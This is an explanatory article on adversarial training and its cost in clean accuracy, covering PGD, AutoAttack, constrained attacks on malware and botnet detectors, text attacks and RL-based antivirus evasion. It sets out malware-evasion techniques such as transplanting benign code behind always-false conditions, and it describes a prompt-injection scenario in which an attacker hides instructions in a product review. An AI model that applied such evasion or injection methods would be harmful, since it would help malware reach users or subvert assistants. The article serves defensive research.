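# Adversarial training against domain-specific attacks and its cost in ordinary accuracy

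## Adversarial training and the accuracy it is judged by

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm alters the inputs so that the model gets them wrong, and the model then learns the correct answers to the altered inputs. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and have since applied it to malware detectors, text classifiers and language models. It usually makes models less accurate on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the adversarially trained models were between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and the kind of attack.

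### Adversarial examples and threat models

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, computes a score for each possible label, and outputs the label with the highest score. The scores are determined by adjustable numbers in the model called parameters. Training runs labelled examples through the model, computes a loss (a number that is large when the correct label scores badly), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss.

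A model can do very well by this standard and still fail on inputs almost identical to its training data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an image classifier's answer by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered within stated limits so that a model gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, classes such attacks as evasion, in which the attacker modifies the input to a trained model, rather than poisoning, which corrupts the model during training.

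The "stated limits" are part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without it nobody can test the claim that a model is robust. An attacker with no limits could, for example, replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

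Attackers' goals differ by field. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce the wrong answer the attacker chose. In malware detection, the defender may care only about malicious files that pass as harmless. Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they know everything about the model, to black-box access, where they can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold.

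A perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), usually limits what the attacker may change. If $x$ is the original input and $x'$ the altered one, the attack must satisfy $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ for some measure of distance $D$. The most common measure for images is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the ordinary geometric length of the whole change, and the $\ell_0$ norm limits how many values change. A small budget is meant to keep the true label the same, so the model's answer should stay the same too. Carlini and colleagues concede that these norms match real threats poorly, since a malware author may rewrite much of a file as long as it still works.

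### A classifier with three weights

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. With weights (2, −1, 0.5) and the input (0.3, 0.1, 0.4), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the correct answer is a positive score, the classifier is right.

An attacker who can move each feature by up to 0.25 does the most damage by lowering every feature with a positive weight and raising every feature with a negative one, each by the full amount. This lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875. The altered input is (0.05, 0.35, 0.15) and its score is −0.175, so the answer flips. The threshold for flipping the answer is a change of 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2 per feature.

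Random changes of the same size do far less harm. Of the eight ways to move three features up or down by 0.25, only one flips the answer. With more features, random changes largely cancel out, while the attacker's changes all move the score in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that the attack changes the score by $\epsilon m n$ for $n$ features with average absolute weight $m$, so tiny changes to hundreds of pixels can add up to a large change in score. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images attacked with a budget of 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

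### The training problem

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small over inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside this objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

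Here $\delta$ is the change to the input, $S$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner maximum holds the model fixed and finds the allowed change that raises its loss the most. The outer minimum holds those changes fixed and adjusts the model to reduce the loss they cause. Training alternates between the two steps because adjusting the model can change which inputs are worst for it.

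In the three-weight example, the inner step has already produced the altered input (0.05, 0.35, 0.15). The outer step can use the perceptron rule, the simplest update rule for linear classifiers, which adds the input to the weights when the model wrongly gives a negative score. The weights become (2.05, −0.65, 0.65), and the worst score within the budget rises from −0.175 to −0.0275, which is still wrong. The worst change to the input is the same as before, so a second update gives weights of (2.1, −0.3, 0.8) and raises the worst score to 0.12. No change of 0.25 or less per feature can now make the model misclassify this input. This example has only one training input, so no other input requires different adjustments. A real dataset has thousands, and changing the weights to protect one input alters the scores of all the others.

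### Projected gradient descent

The inner step has an exact solution for a linear model, but no known method can compute one for a neural network in reasonable time, so training relies on an approximate search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues run as follows under an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original input.
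2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, its sign indicates whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction.
4. Project: if any pixel has drifted further than $\epsilon$ from its original value, pull it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and hand the result to the outer step.

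In symbols, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs the loss; it is descent on the negative loss.) On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

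The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is an older attack that needs less computation because it takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. It finds the worst perturbation exactly for a linear model but can fall well short of it where a network's loss curves. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to handle that narrow set of examples but had no resistance to PGD. What a model learns to resist depends heavily on the attack used in the inner step. Training on random noise helps even less. In the 2014 experiments on handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, a network trained on random shifts of the same size misclassified 86.2%, and one trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9%.

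Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD finds something close to the worst case by starting it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients would not do much better. This is decent evidence about that class of attacker, but it cannot rule out rare, much worse points that the search never reaches. The outer step, which updates the model on its worst-case inputs, also lacks a full proof. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies it only under conditions that do not strictly hold for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

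Adversarial training requires more model capacity and computing time than ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer to every input, although they could learn the task from ordinary data. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, cite a computing time 8 to 10 times that of normal training, which is about what one would expect from seven attack steps for every model update. They also describe a variant that needs less computation, adversarial retraining, which generates the altered inputs once, adds them to the dataset and trains again. Those inputs target the old model and are not updated as the new one changes.

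### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a named attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues' results for one CIFAR-10 network show why the attack must be named. Every attack in these results has a budget of 8.

| Attack on the same hardened network | Accuracy |
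|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

Anyone who wanted to advertise this network could truthfully say that it keeps 86% accuracy under PGD. An attacker with full access and 20 steps brings it down to 45.8%. (The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so the protection cost about 8 points here.)

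Robust accuracy depends just as much on the budget $\epsilon$. The three-weight classifier above is robust on its one input at a budget of 0.19 but not at 0.21. Over a whole test set, robust accuracy therefore equals clean accuracy when $\epsilon$ is zero and falls as $\epsilon$ grows.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. If the goal is any wrong answer and the count includes only inputs that the model originally got right, the 20-step attack in the table has a success rate of about 47.5%, since 45.8 is 52.5% of 87.3. Papers that count all inputs, or require a particular wrong answer, may report a different rate for the same model. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems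 that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models or goals.

### AutoAttack

Measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate because an attack can miss a harmful change that exists within the budget. The score alone does not show whether a failed attack missed such a change or whether none existed.

A defence can cause such misses without making the model any safer. PGD normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which shrinks towards zero as the model becomes very confident. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant leaves every answer unchanged, but it can push the confidence so high that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, a problem known as gradient masking. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein,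 2020) reports that one CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy against an improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but 41.16% against the same search on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings so that testers cannot tune them badly. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, each using one of the losses just described. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and checks the model's scores instead of using gradients, which makes it useful where gradients are misleading. AutoAttack counts a defence as failing on an input if any of the four attacks succeeds.

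Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models whose answers involve no randomness. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The accuracy of the network of Mądry and colleagues fell comparatively little, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

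AutoAttack remains the basis of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image models. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that the ranking tests only one perturbation budget for each norm. When they varied the budget, nearly every defence changed rank; on CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_2$ norm, 17 moved by at least five positions. Their combination of attacks, which estimates the whole curve of accuracy against budget, matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 defences they held back for testing.

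All of this takes the set $S$ as given, and for images $S$ is mostly a convention about pixels. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) remark in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the right set depends on the domain. The choice of set could change how much ordinary accuracy is lost. Suppose that in the three-weight example the attacker cannot change the first feature. The score can then fall by only 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, to 0.325, so the original classifier needs no hardening on that input. In general, shrinking $S$ can only lower the worst-case loss that training has to minimize. That does not guarantee better clean accuracy, and it does not settle how the model will handle attacks outside the smaller set. Realistic attacks can also be slow to generate. Those that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested took from 3.8 to 22,650 times as long per example as the generic ones. Can training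 on only the attacks that matter in a field protect a model with less loss of ordinary accuracy?

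## Defining and generating a domain's attacks

To train only on the attacks that matter in a field, a defender needs a definition of the set $S$ of changes that attackers can make, and an algorithm that finds harmful members of $S$ fast enough for training. Both are straightforward for images, but in most other fields the definition takes expert knowledge and the search can be slow.

### Size limits and feature constraints

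For images, $S$ usually consists of the changes within the $\ell_\infty$ budget that keep each pixel value a whole number from 0 to 255. An attacker who has the image file can set each pixel independently of the others, so every member of $S$ is an image that someone could save and send. (Stickers and other printed patterns need a different set, since they must still work after a camera has photographed them.)

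Few other inputs can be changed this freely. Classifiers for network traffic or malware often take a list of measurements that depend on one another. Dyrmishi and colleagues give an example from detecting botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The features include the number of bytes sent, the number of connections and the number of bytes per connection, and the bytes sent must equal the product of the other two. Ten connections of 500 bytes make 5,000 bytes. If an attack raises the total to 5,200 without changing the other two features, the altered input describes traffic that cannot exist.

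Other constraints fix a feature that the attacker cannot alter, or require a whole number or a yes/no value. Sums can matter too. In the Windows malware data of Dyrmishi and colleagues, a group of yes/no features records which system functions a program imports, and the number of yeses has to stay below a separate feature that holds the total number of imports. If $\Omega$ stands for all such rules, the set of permitted changes to an input $x$ becomes

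$$S_\Omega(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \ \text{satisfies}\ \Omega\}$$

The three-weight classifier from the previous section shows how much a domain's rules can limit an attack. It has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and scores 0.7 on the input (0.3, 0.1, 0.4), and the attacker may move each feature by up to 0.25. Preventing changes to the first feature was enough to keep the attacker from changing the classifier's answer. Suppose instead that the third feature must always equal the sum of the first two, as it does in the original input. The earlier attack violates this rule, and the best attack that satisfies it is weaker.

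| Rules on the attacker | Worst permitted input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit only | (0.05, 0.35, 0.15) | −0.175 |
| Third feature equals the sum of the first two | (0.05, 0.35, 0.40) | −0.05 |
| First feature fixed | (0.30, 0.35, 0.15) | 0.325 |
| Both rules | (0.30, 0.35, 0.65) | 0.575 |

The two rules together cut the largest possible fall in the score from 0.875 to 0.125.

Generic attacks rarely satisfy a domain's constraints by chance. Dyrmishi and colleagues checked attacks against the written constraints for botnet traffic and Windows malware, and none of the PGD examples passed in either domain. Examples that fail this check cannot exist in reality, and even those that pass may be impossible, because the written constraints seldom cover everything about a real file or network.

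### Changing the object instead of its features

Malware authors change a program's features only indirectly, by editing the program from which the detector's software computes them. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the programs, documents or images the problem space and the numbers the model uses the feature space. A function $\varphi$ maps each object $z$ to its features $x = \varphi(z)$.

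For images this mapping is differentiable, so the attacker can use gradients to work out how to change the pixels. For software the mapping is usually not differentiable, and it has no inverse, so an attacker may know exactly which features would fool the detector but not how to write a working program that has them. The natural description of $S$ is then a set of operations that the attacker applies to the object one after another: $z' = T_n(\dots T_2(T_1(z)))$.

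Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for such a sequence. The attacker must be able to perform the operations automatically. The altered object must keep the behaviour that matters, which they define as passing a chosen suite of tests, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. It must look genuine to a person who inspects it. It must also survive preprocessing, meaning any automatic clean-up outside the model, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs.

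The last condition rules out some attacks that work in theory. An earlier attack on Android malware detectors added entries to an app's manifest, the file in which the app declares the permissions it wants. The malware still ran, but a defender could detect the unused permissions and delete them before classification. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) write that a common mistake in this field is to assume that an attack is realistic because the malicious function survives. In the extended version of the original paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts" in the list of conditions.

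Pierazzi and colleagues apply their conditions to published attacks from many fields. The table gives five of them.

| Object | Operations | What keeps the meaning or behaviour | Clean-up before classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Change pixel values | A size limit on the change | Not considered |
| Text | Change characters or swap words | Similar-looking characters, words of similar meaning | Not considered |
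| PDF file | Add or remove elements of the file's structure | A test run confirms the malicious network activity | Removing irrelevant features such as font objects would disrupt the attack |
| Windows program | Append bytes at the end | The original code stays untouched | Removing redundant bytes would disrupt the attack |
| Android app | Add code from harmless apps | The added code never runs | The attack survives removal of redundant code |

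The attack in the last row is their own, and its main target, DREBIN, is a linear classifier like the three-weight example, with 10,000 yes/no features in their experiments. The features record whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses or components. The attacker reads off the features with the most benign weights, finds harmless apps that have them, and cuts out the pieces of code responsible. The attack then inserts these pieces into the malware behind a condition that is always false but that automatic analysis cannot easily prove false. To avoid suspicion, each piece may add at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous. The attack fooled DREBIN on every malicious app that it had detected, and did the same to a hardened version with more evenly spread weights. (These results leave out apps on which the code-editing software crashed.)

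Each insertion also adds features that the attacker did not intend. For example, a call to a system function needs valid parameters and supporting code, which add features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write the modified feature vector as $x + \delta + \eta$, where $\delta$ is the intended change and $\eta$ the side effects. Suppose a linear detector gives malware positive scores, and the attacker inserts code to add a feature with weight −0.4. If that code also adds features with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, the insertion raises the score by 0.1 and makes detection more likely. In general, the attacker cannot calculate $\eta$ in advance and has to search for insertions that lower the score.

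Two theorems in the same paper connect the two spaces. An attack on the object can exist only if an attack on the features exists under the constraints $\Omega$. The reverse holds if the attacker also has operations that can produce every feature change $\Omega$ allows, which is true of pixels but rarely of software. The first theorem means that a model that withstands every change in $\Omega$ also withstands every real edit, as long as $\Omega$ includes everything real edits can do to the features. However, the model must also withstand changes that no real file could produce, which may reduce clean accuracy without improving security.

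### Text in a place where the attacker can write

A language model that reads web pages or e-mails for a user receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved material as one text. An outside attacker usually controls only part of the retrieved material. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the 40 reviews on a product page, where anyone can post a review of up to 500 characters. The attacker can write anything in one review but cannot change the user's request or the other 39 reviews.

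A limit on the size of the change makes little sense here, because the attacker can write a new review from scratch rather than disguise an existing one. $S$ therefore contains every string that fits in the space. Even with an alphabet of 100 characters, there are $100^{500}$, or $10^{1000}$, strings of the full length. The attacker is limited instead by the position and length of the text and the number of reviews that one person can post. The correct answer is still the summary that the user asked for, so training uses that summary as its target.

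The four conditions of Pierazzi and colleagues also apply here, although some are less restrictive. A malicious review has almost no meaning to preserve. It has to look genuine only if a person will see it, and an attacker can hide text on a web page by giving it the same colour as the background. Preprocessing still matters if the site strips formatting or cuts off long posts. The defender also has to vary the attack's position in training. If the malicious text were always in the last review, a model could learn to ignore instructions there but still follow those in the first.

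### Sets that leave out a real attack

Removing impossible changes from $S$ loses no protection against real attackers, but removing possible ones can leave a model more vulnerable than it was before training. Suppose the defender of the three-weight classifier wrongly believes that attackers cannot alter the first feature. Training on that assumption rewards the model for relying on the first feature, because it looks safe. Moving half a unit of weight from the third feature to the first gives weights of (2.5, −1, 0). On the same input, the worst score that the defender considers possible rises from 0.325 to 0.40, so the defender's own tests would show an improvement. The actual worst score, which allows for changes to the first feature, falls from −0.175 to −0.225.

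Bostani and colleagues found that adversarial training can protect a model well against one realistic attack and barely at all against another. They trained a neural network to detect Android malware while attacking it with PK-Greedy, a version of the code-transplanting attack described above with a limit on the number of changes. This training raised robust accuracy by 63.6% against PK-Greedy but by only 0.3% against EvadeDroid, another realistic attack that works without knowledge of the model's internals. Training the same kind of network on JSMA, a gradient attack that changes features regardless of whether a real app could have them, raised robust accuracy by 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid.

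So the realistic training attack gave much narrower protection than the unrealistic one. A defender can leave out a real attack by defining $S$ to exclude it, or by using a search that never reaches it. The second seems more likely here, because both attacks edit real apps but choose their edits differently. The outcome also depended on the features used to represent the apps. With a smaller and denser set, training on EvadeDroid gave a network strong protection against both attacks. Bostani and colleagues recommend comparing the features that training attacks change with those that likely real attacks change, since protection was better where the two overlapped.

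### How attack generators work

The next choice is how to search $S$. Gradient methods need a differentiable model and constraints written as formulas. FENCE, the method that Dyrmishi and colleagues used for botnet traffic, sorts features into families linked by constraints. It finds the feature whose change would help the attacker most, changes it, and recalculates the rest of its family. For instance, if it changes the number of connections, it must also change the total number of bytes. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values, then finds a change that keeps the whole perturbation within the budget. The result is a list of feature values that satisfies the constraints. A separate program, which has to be written for each domain, can turn that list back into traffic.

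A simpler approach runs ordinary PGD and then projects the result onto the constraints, but repairing one violation can cause another. In the three-weight example with the sum rule, the unconstrained attack ends at (0.05, 0.35, 0.15). The nearest point that obeys the rule is about (−0.03, 0.27, 0.23), but this moves the first feature 0.33 from its original value, which exceeds the limit of 0.25. The attack has to satisfy the rule and the limit together, which becomes harder as the number of rules grows. Gradient methods also do not apply directly to models such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. For their random-forest malware detector, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran PGD on a neural network of similar accuracy, so the examples targeted that network instead of the forest.

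A common way to attack text models is greedy word replacement, which needs only the model's scores and a source of synonyms. TextFooler ranks a sentence's words by their importance to the model's answer, then replaces the most important ones with synonyms. One way to measure importance without gradients is to delete each word in turn and see how much the score falls. Dyrmishi and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler could change "poorly executed comedy" to "faintly executed comedy".

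Greedy search takes far fewer queries than testing every combination of replacements. A sentence of 20 words with ten candidate replacements for each has $11^{20}$ possible versions, counting the choice to leave a word alone. Ranking the words takes 20 queries, and trying every replacement once takes at most 200 more. But a search that fixes one word at a time can miss two replacements that work only in combination. Replacements can also change the meaning, as when "poorly executed" becomes "faintly executed". Still, TextFooler's results are far more natural than those of DeepWordBug, which swaps characters and could produce "pKorly executed comedy". An automatic proofreading service filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples and 7.31% of those from TextFooler.

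When each candidate is a program file, the attacker can use genetic search, which keeps a population of candidates, selects the best and alters them again. AIMED applies it to Windows malware, with ten edits per file in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. An isolated test environment called a sandbox runs each variant to check that it still works. If it does, the attack extracts its features and asks the detector for a verdict. AIMED then favours variants according to whether they work and evade detection, how similar they are to the original, and which generation they belong to. It needs no gradients and returns a working malicious file. (Language models can do a similar search over text by proposing and refining rewrites.)

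The sandbox makes AIMED slow, and AIMED's set of edits limits which attacks it can find. None of the edits imports a new code library, so AIMED never changed the features that describe libraries, although an attacker could. MoEvA2 avoids the need for a sandbox by running the genetic search on features instead of files, under written constraints. All the malware examples it produced satisfied the constraints, but this doesn't guarantee that a real program with those features exists. MoEvA2 mostly changed features that count how often each byte value occurs in the file, apparently because the constraints on those features were the easiest to satisfy.

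### An attacker that learns

In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) generate attacks with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They target a component of a commercial antivirus product that classifies programs from a report of what they did in a sandbox, such as the files they opened, the commands they ran and the system functions they used.

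The agent may only make changes to a report that a malware author could cause. It may add entries to any of the report's 13 categories, because a program can always do something extra. It may replace entries in every category except system functions, where a replacement could break the malware. It may not remove entries, since that would require rewriting the source code. At each step the agent chooses the kind of edit, the category, and how to form the new text, for example from random characters or from words that are common in harmless reports. It earns a reward of 1 if the detector classifies the report as harmless before the edits run out, and 0 otherwise. The limit was 1,000 or 2,000 edits, on reports that average about 1,000 entries.

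Training produces many altered reports and a policy, which is a rule for choosing edits that the agent can apply to reports it has not seen. A search that starts over on each file does not learn from earlier ones. But training takes so many trials that running a real program after every edit would have taken Tsingenopoulos and colleagues about seven years on their equipment. They edited the reports directly instead, which took about 45 hours. The editing rules therefore have to keep each report consistent. If the agent renames a file in one category, for example, it has to rename it everywhere else in the report. The team modified the sandbox software to confirm that such changes were possible, but checked only a handful of altered runs by hand.

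They also prove that a model is robust with probability $p$ against a set of edits exactly when the best possible agent earns an average reward of $1-p$. The theorem is hard to use as a guarantee because nobody can be sure that a trained agent is the best possible one, and a better agent might succeed where it fails.

### When to generate the attacks

Defenders can add the generated attacks to training on several schedules. Adversarial retraining, described earlier, uses a single stored batch of attacks. Adversarial fine-tuning starts with ordinary epochs (passes through the data), then switches to epochs on adversarial examples. Full adversarial training runs the attack against the current model throughout. With 10,000 training inputs, five epochs and one attack per input, retraining needs 10,000 attacks. Fine-tuning with one ordinary epoch and four adversarial ones needs 40,000, and full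 adversarial training needs 50,000.

Stored attacks become outdated as the model changes. The three-weight classifier became robust on its input after two updates. A third update, to widen the margin, would give weights of (2.15, 0.05, 0.95). The second weight would then be positive, so the attacker should lower the second feature instead of raising it. The stored attack would give a score of 0.2675, while a fresh one would give 0.2425. The gap is small because the model has only three weights and has barely changed. In a network with millions of parameters, a stored attack may lose its effect entirely while different attacks start to work.

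The time needed to generate attacks often determines the training schedule. Dyrmishi and colleagues used fine-tuning for text and full adversarial training for botnet traffic. For malware, where AIMED was slowest, they retrained with attacks on 1,500 malicious files. These choices followed each field's practice, but they make the fields harder to compare because the schedule changes along with the attack.

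Tsingenopoulos and colleagues use a schedule between the extremes. In each of 15 rounds, the agent attacks the current detector, its altered reports join the stored ones, and the detector trains for one epoch on a mixture of ordinary and altered reports. They then test the finished detector against a new agent trained from scratch, because accuracy against the old agent would show only that the detector had learned to recognize that agent's edits. Each run is a series of edits to one report, and the success rate is the share of runs that end in evasion. With up to 1,000 edits, the success rate was 73.8% against the original detector and 0% against the hardened one. With up to 2,000, it was 80.2% and 1.6%. Gradient-based adversarial training barely helped, leaving success rates of about 72% at both limits.

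The hardened detector's clean accuracy rose from 99.0% to 99.1%. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that it also had 15 extra rounds of training, which may account for the small gain. Even so, the results show no sign of a loss, which is encouraging for training on a carefully defined set of attacks. The result covers one detector and one list of permitted edits, and the new agent in the final test used the same list.

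### Single-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

Another way to save time is to keep generating fresh attacks but use less computation for each one. A seven-step PGD attack needs seven gradient computations, and updating the model takes one more. Single-step FGSM reduces the total from eight to two, so training takes about a quarter of the computation. However, FGSM training can leave a network with no resistance to PGD, as the previous section described, and this failure can appear suddenly in a training run that had been going well.

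Suppose that the budget is 8, and let $d$ be the distance that an attacker has moved an input in the direction of the gradient. A positive score means that the model is right. Early in training the score might fall in a straight line, $1-d$, so that the single-step attack lands at $d=8$ with a score of −7. Training then pushes up the score at that point. The network can do this by flattening the whole line, which makes it more robust. It can also bend the line so that the score dips and recovers just in time, as in

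$$s(d) = 1 - d + \frac{d^2}{8}$$

The score is now 1 at both $d=0$ and $d=8$, so the single-step attack fails and its training loss is low. The score is −0.5 at $d=2$ and −1 at $d=4$, so PGD with steps of 2 succeeds on its first step. Single-step training never includes these intermediate points, so it doesn't correct the errors there.

In real networks this is known as catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy under PGD can drop to almost zero within a single epoch, while accuracy on single-step examples rises. Clean accuracy often stays high, so monitoring it alone can miss the collapse. Starting from a random point within the budget or taking a smaller step makes the collapse less likely but doesn't always prevent it, and larger budgets increase the risk. A sensible precaution is to run a short PGD attack on held-out inputs regularly and return to an earlier saved model if robust accuracy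 suddenly falls.

Multi-step training can produce abrupt differences too. Bostani and colleagues used PGD to harden decision trees for malware detection and tested them against PK-Greedy with matching budgets. Robust accuracy was 58.1% at a budget of 50 feature changes, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60. The models were trained separately, so the drop at 55 was not catastrophic overfitting, but a defender who tested only one of these budgets could have judged the method very differently.

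## Balancing ordinary and attacked inputs during training

A developer can adjust the budget of the training attacks, the share of training inputs that the attack alters, and the weight of those inputs in the loss. Changing any of these settings can raise robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy, or the reverse.

### Budget, share and weight

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with PGD at five budgets, then tested each version with AutoAttack.

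| Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, budget 2 | AutoAttack, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.1% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 71.3% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 74.2% | 26.8% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 68.1% | 31.3% |

Training with a budget of 1 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises accuracy against weak attacks by 69. Increasing the budget from 4 to 8 lowers clean accuracy by another 4.4 points and raises accuracy against strong attacks by only 4.5, while accuracy against weak attacks falls by about six. A defender who expects small changes therefore loses accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs by training against large ones.

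Clean accuracy can fall much less in other fields. Hou and Liu also trained a news classifier to resist TextFooler, with a budget that limits how far a replacement word may differ from the original. Training at the largest budget cut clean accuracy from 94.2% to 93.1% and raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 7.9% to 23.3%.

The other two settings are closely related. Let $L_c$ be the loss on an unaltered input and $L_a$ the loss on its attacked version. If training attacks each input with probability $q$, the average loss is

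$$(1-q)\,L_c + q\,L_a$$

A developer can get the same average by computing the loss on both the ordinary and the attacked version of every input and giving the attacked loss a weight of $q$. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this the weighted-average method and treats it as the standard way to balance accuracy on ordinary and attacked inputs. Setting $q=1$ gives the original training problem of Mądry and colleagues, which uses only attacked inputs.

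The two methods differ mainly in computing time. With seven-step PGD and $q=0.5$, attacking half of the inputs takes an average of 4.5 gradient computations per input, 3.5 for the attacks and one for the update. Computing both losses on every input takes nine.

Developers can also mix budgets. When Hou and Liu drew the training budget at random from the five values, the network reached 87.6% clean accuracy and 39.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD at a budget of 8. Both figures fell between those of the network trained only at 4 (88.5% and 36.6%) and the one trained only at 8 (84.1% and 43.1%).

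### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, design their loss around the two ways in which a model can fail under attack. An input counts towards the robust error if any allowed change, including no change at all, leads to a wrong answer. Either the model already gets the unaltered input wrong, or it gets the input right but a decision boundary lies within reach of the attacker. No input can belong to both groups, so the error rates add up:

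$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is 100% minus clean accuracy, and the boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly when clean but misclassifies under attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Its natural error was therefore 12.7% and its measured boundary error 41.5%, for a total robust error of 54.2%.

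Reducing either natural error or boundary error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues imagine inputs spread evenly along a line, where the correct label switches between positive and negative at intervals of $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows every switch has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because every input is within $\epsilon$ of a switch. A classifier that labels every input positive is more robust even though it ignores the inputs, with a natural error of 50% and no boundary error.

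Their training method, TRADES, has one loss term for each kind of error and a weight $\beta$ to balance them. (The original paper writes the weight as $1/\lambda$.) *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives a common form of the loss, which for one input is

$$-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big)$$

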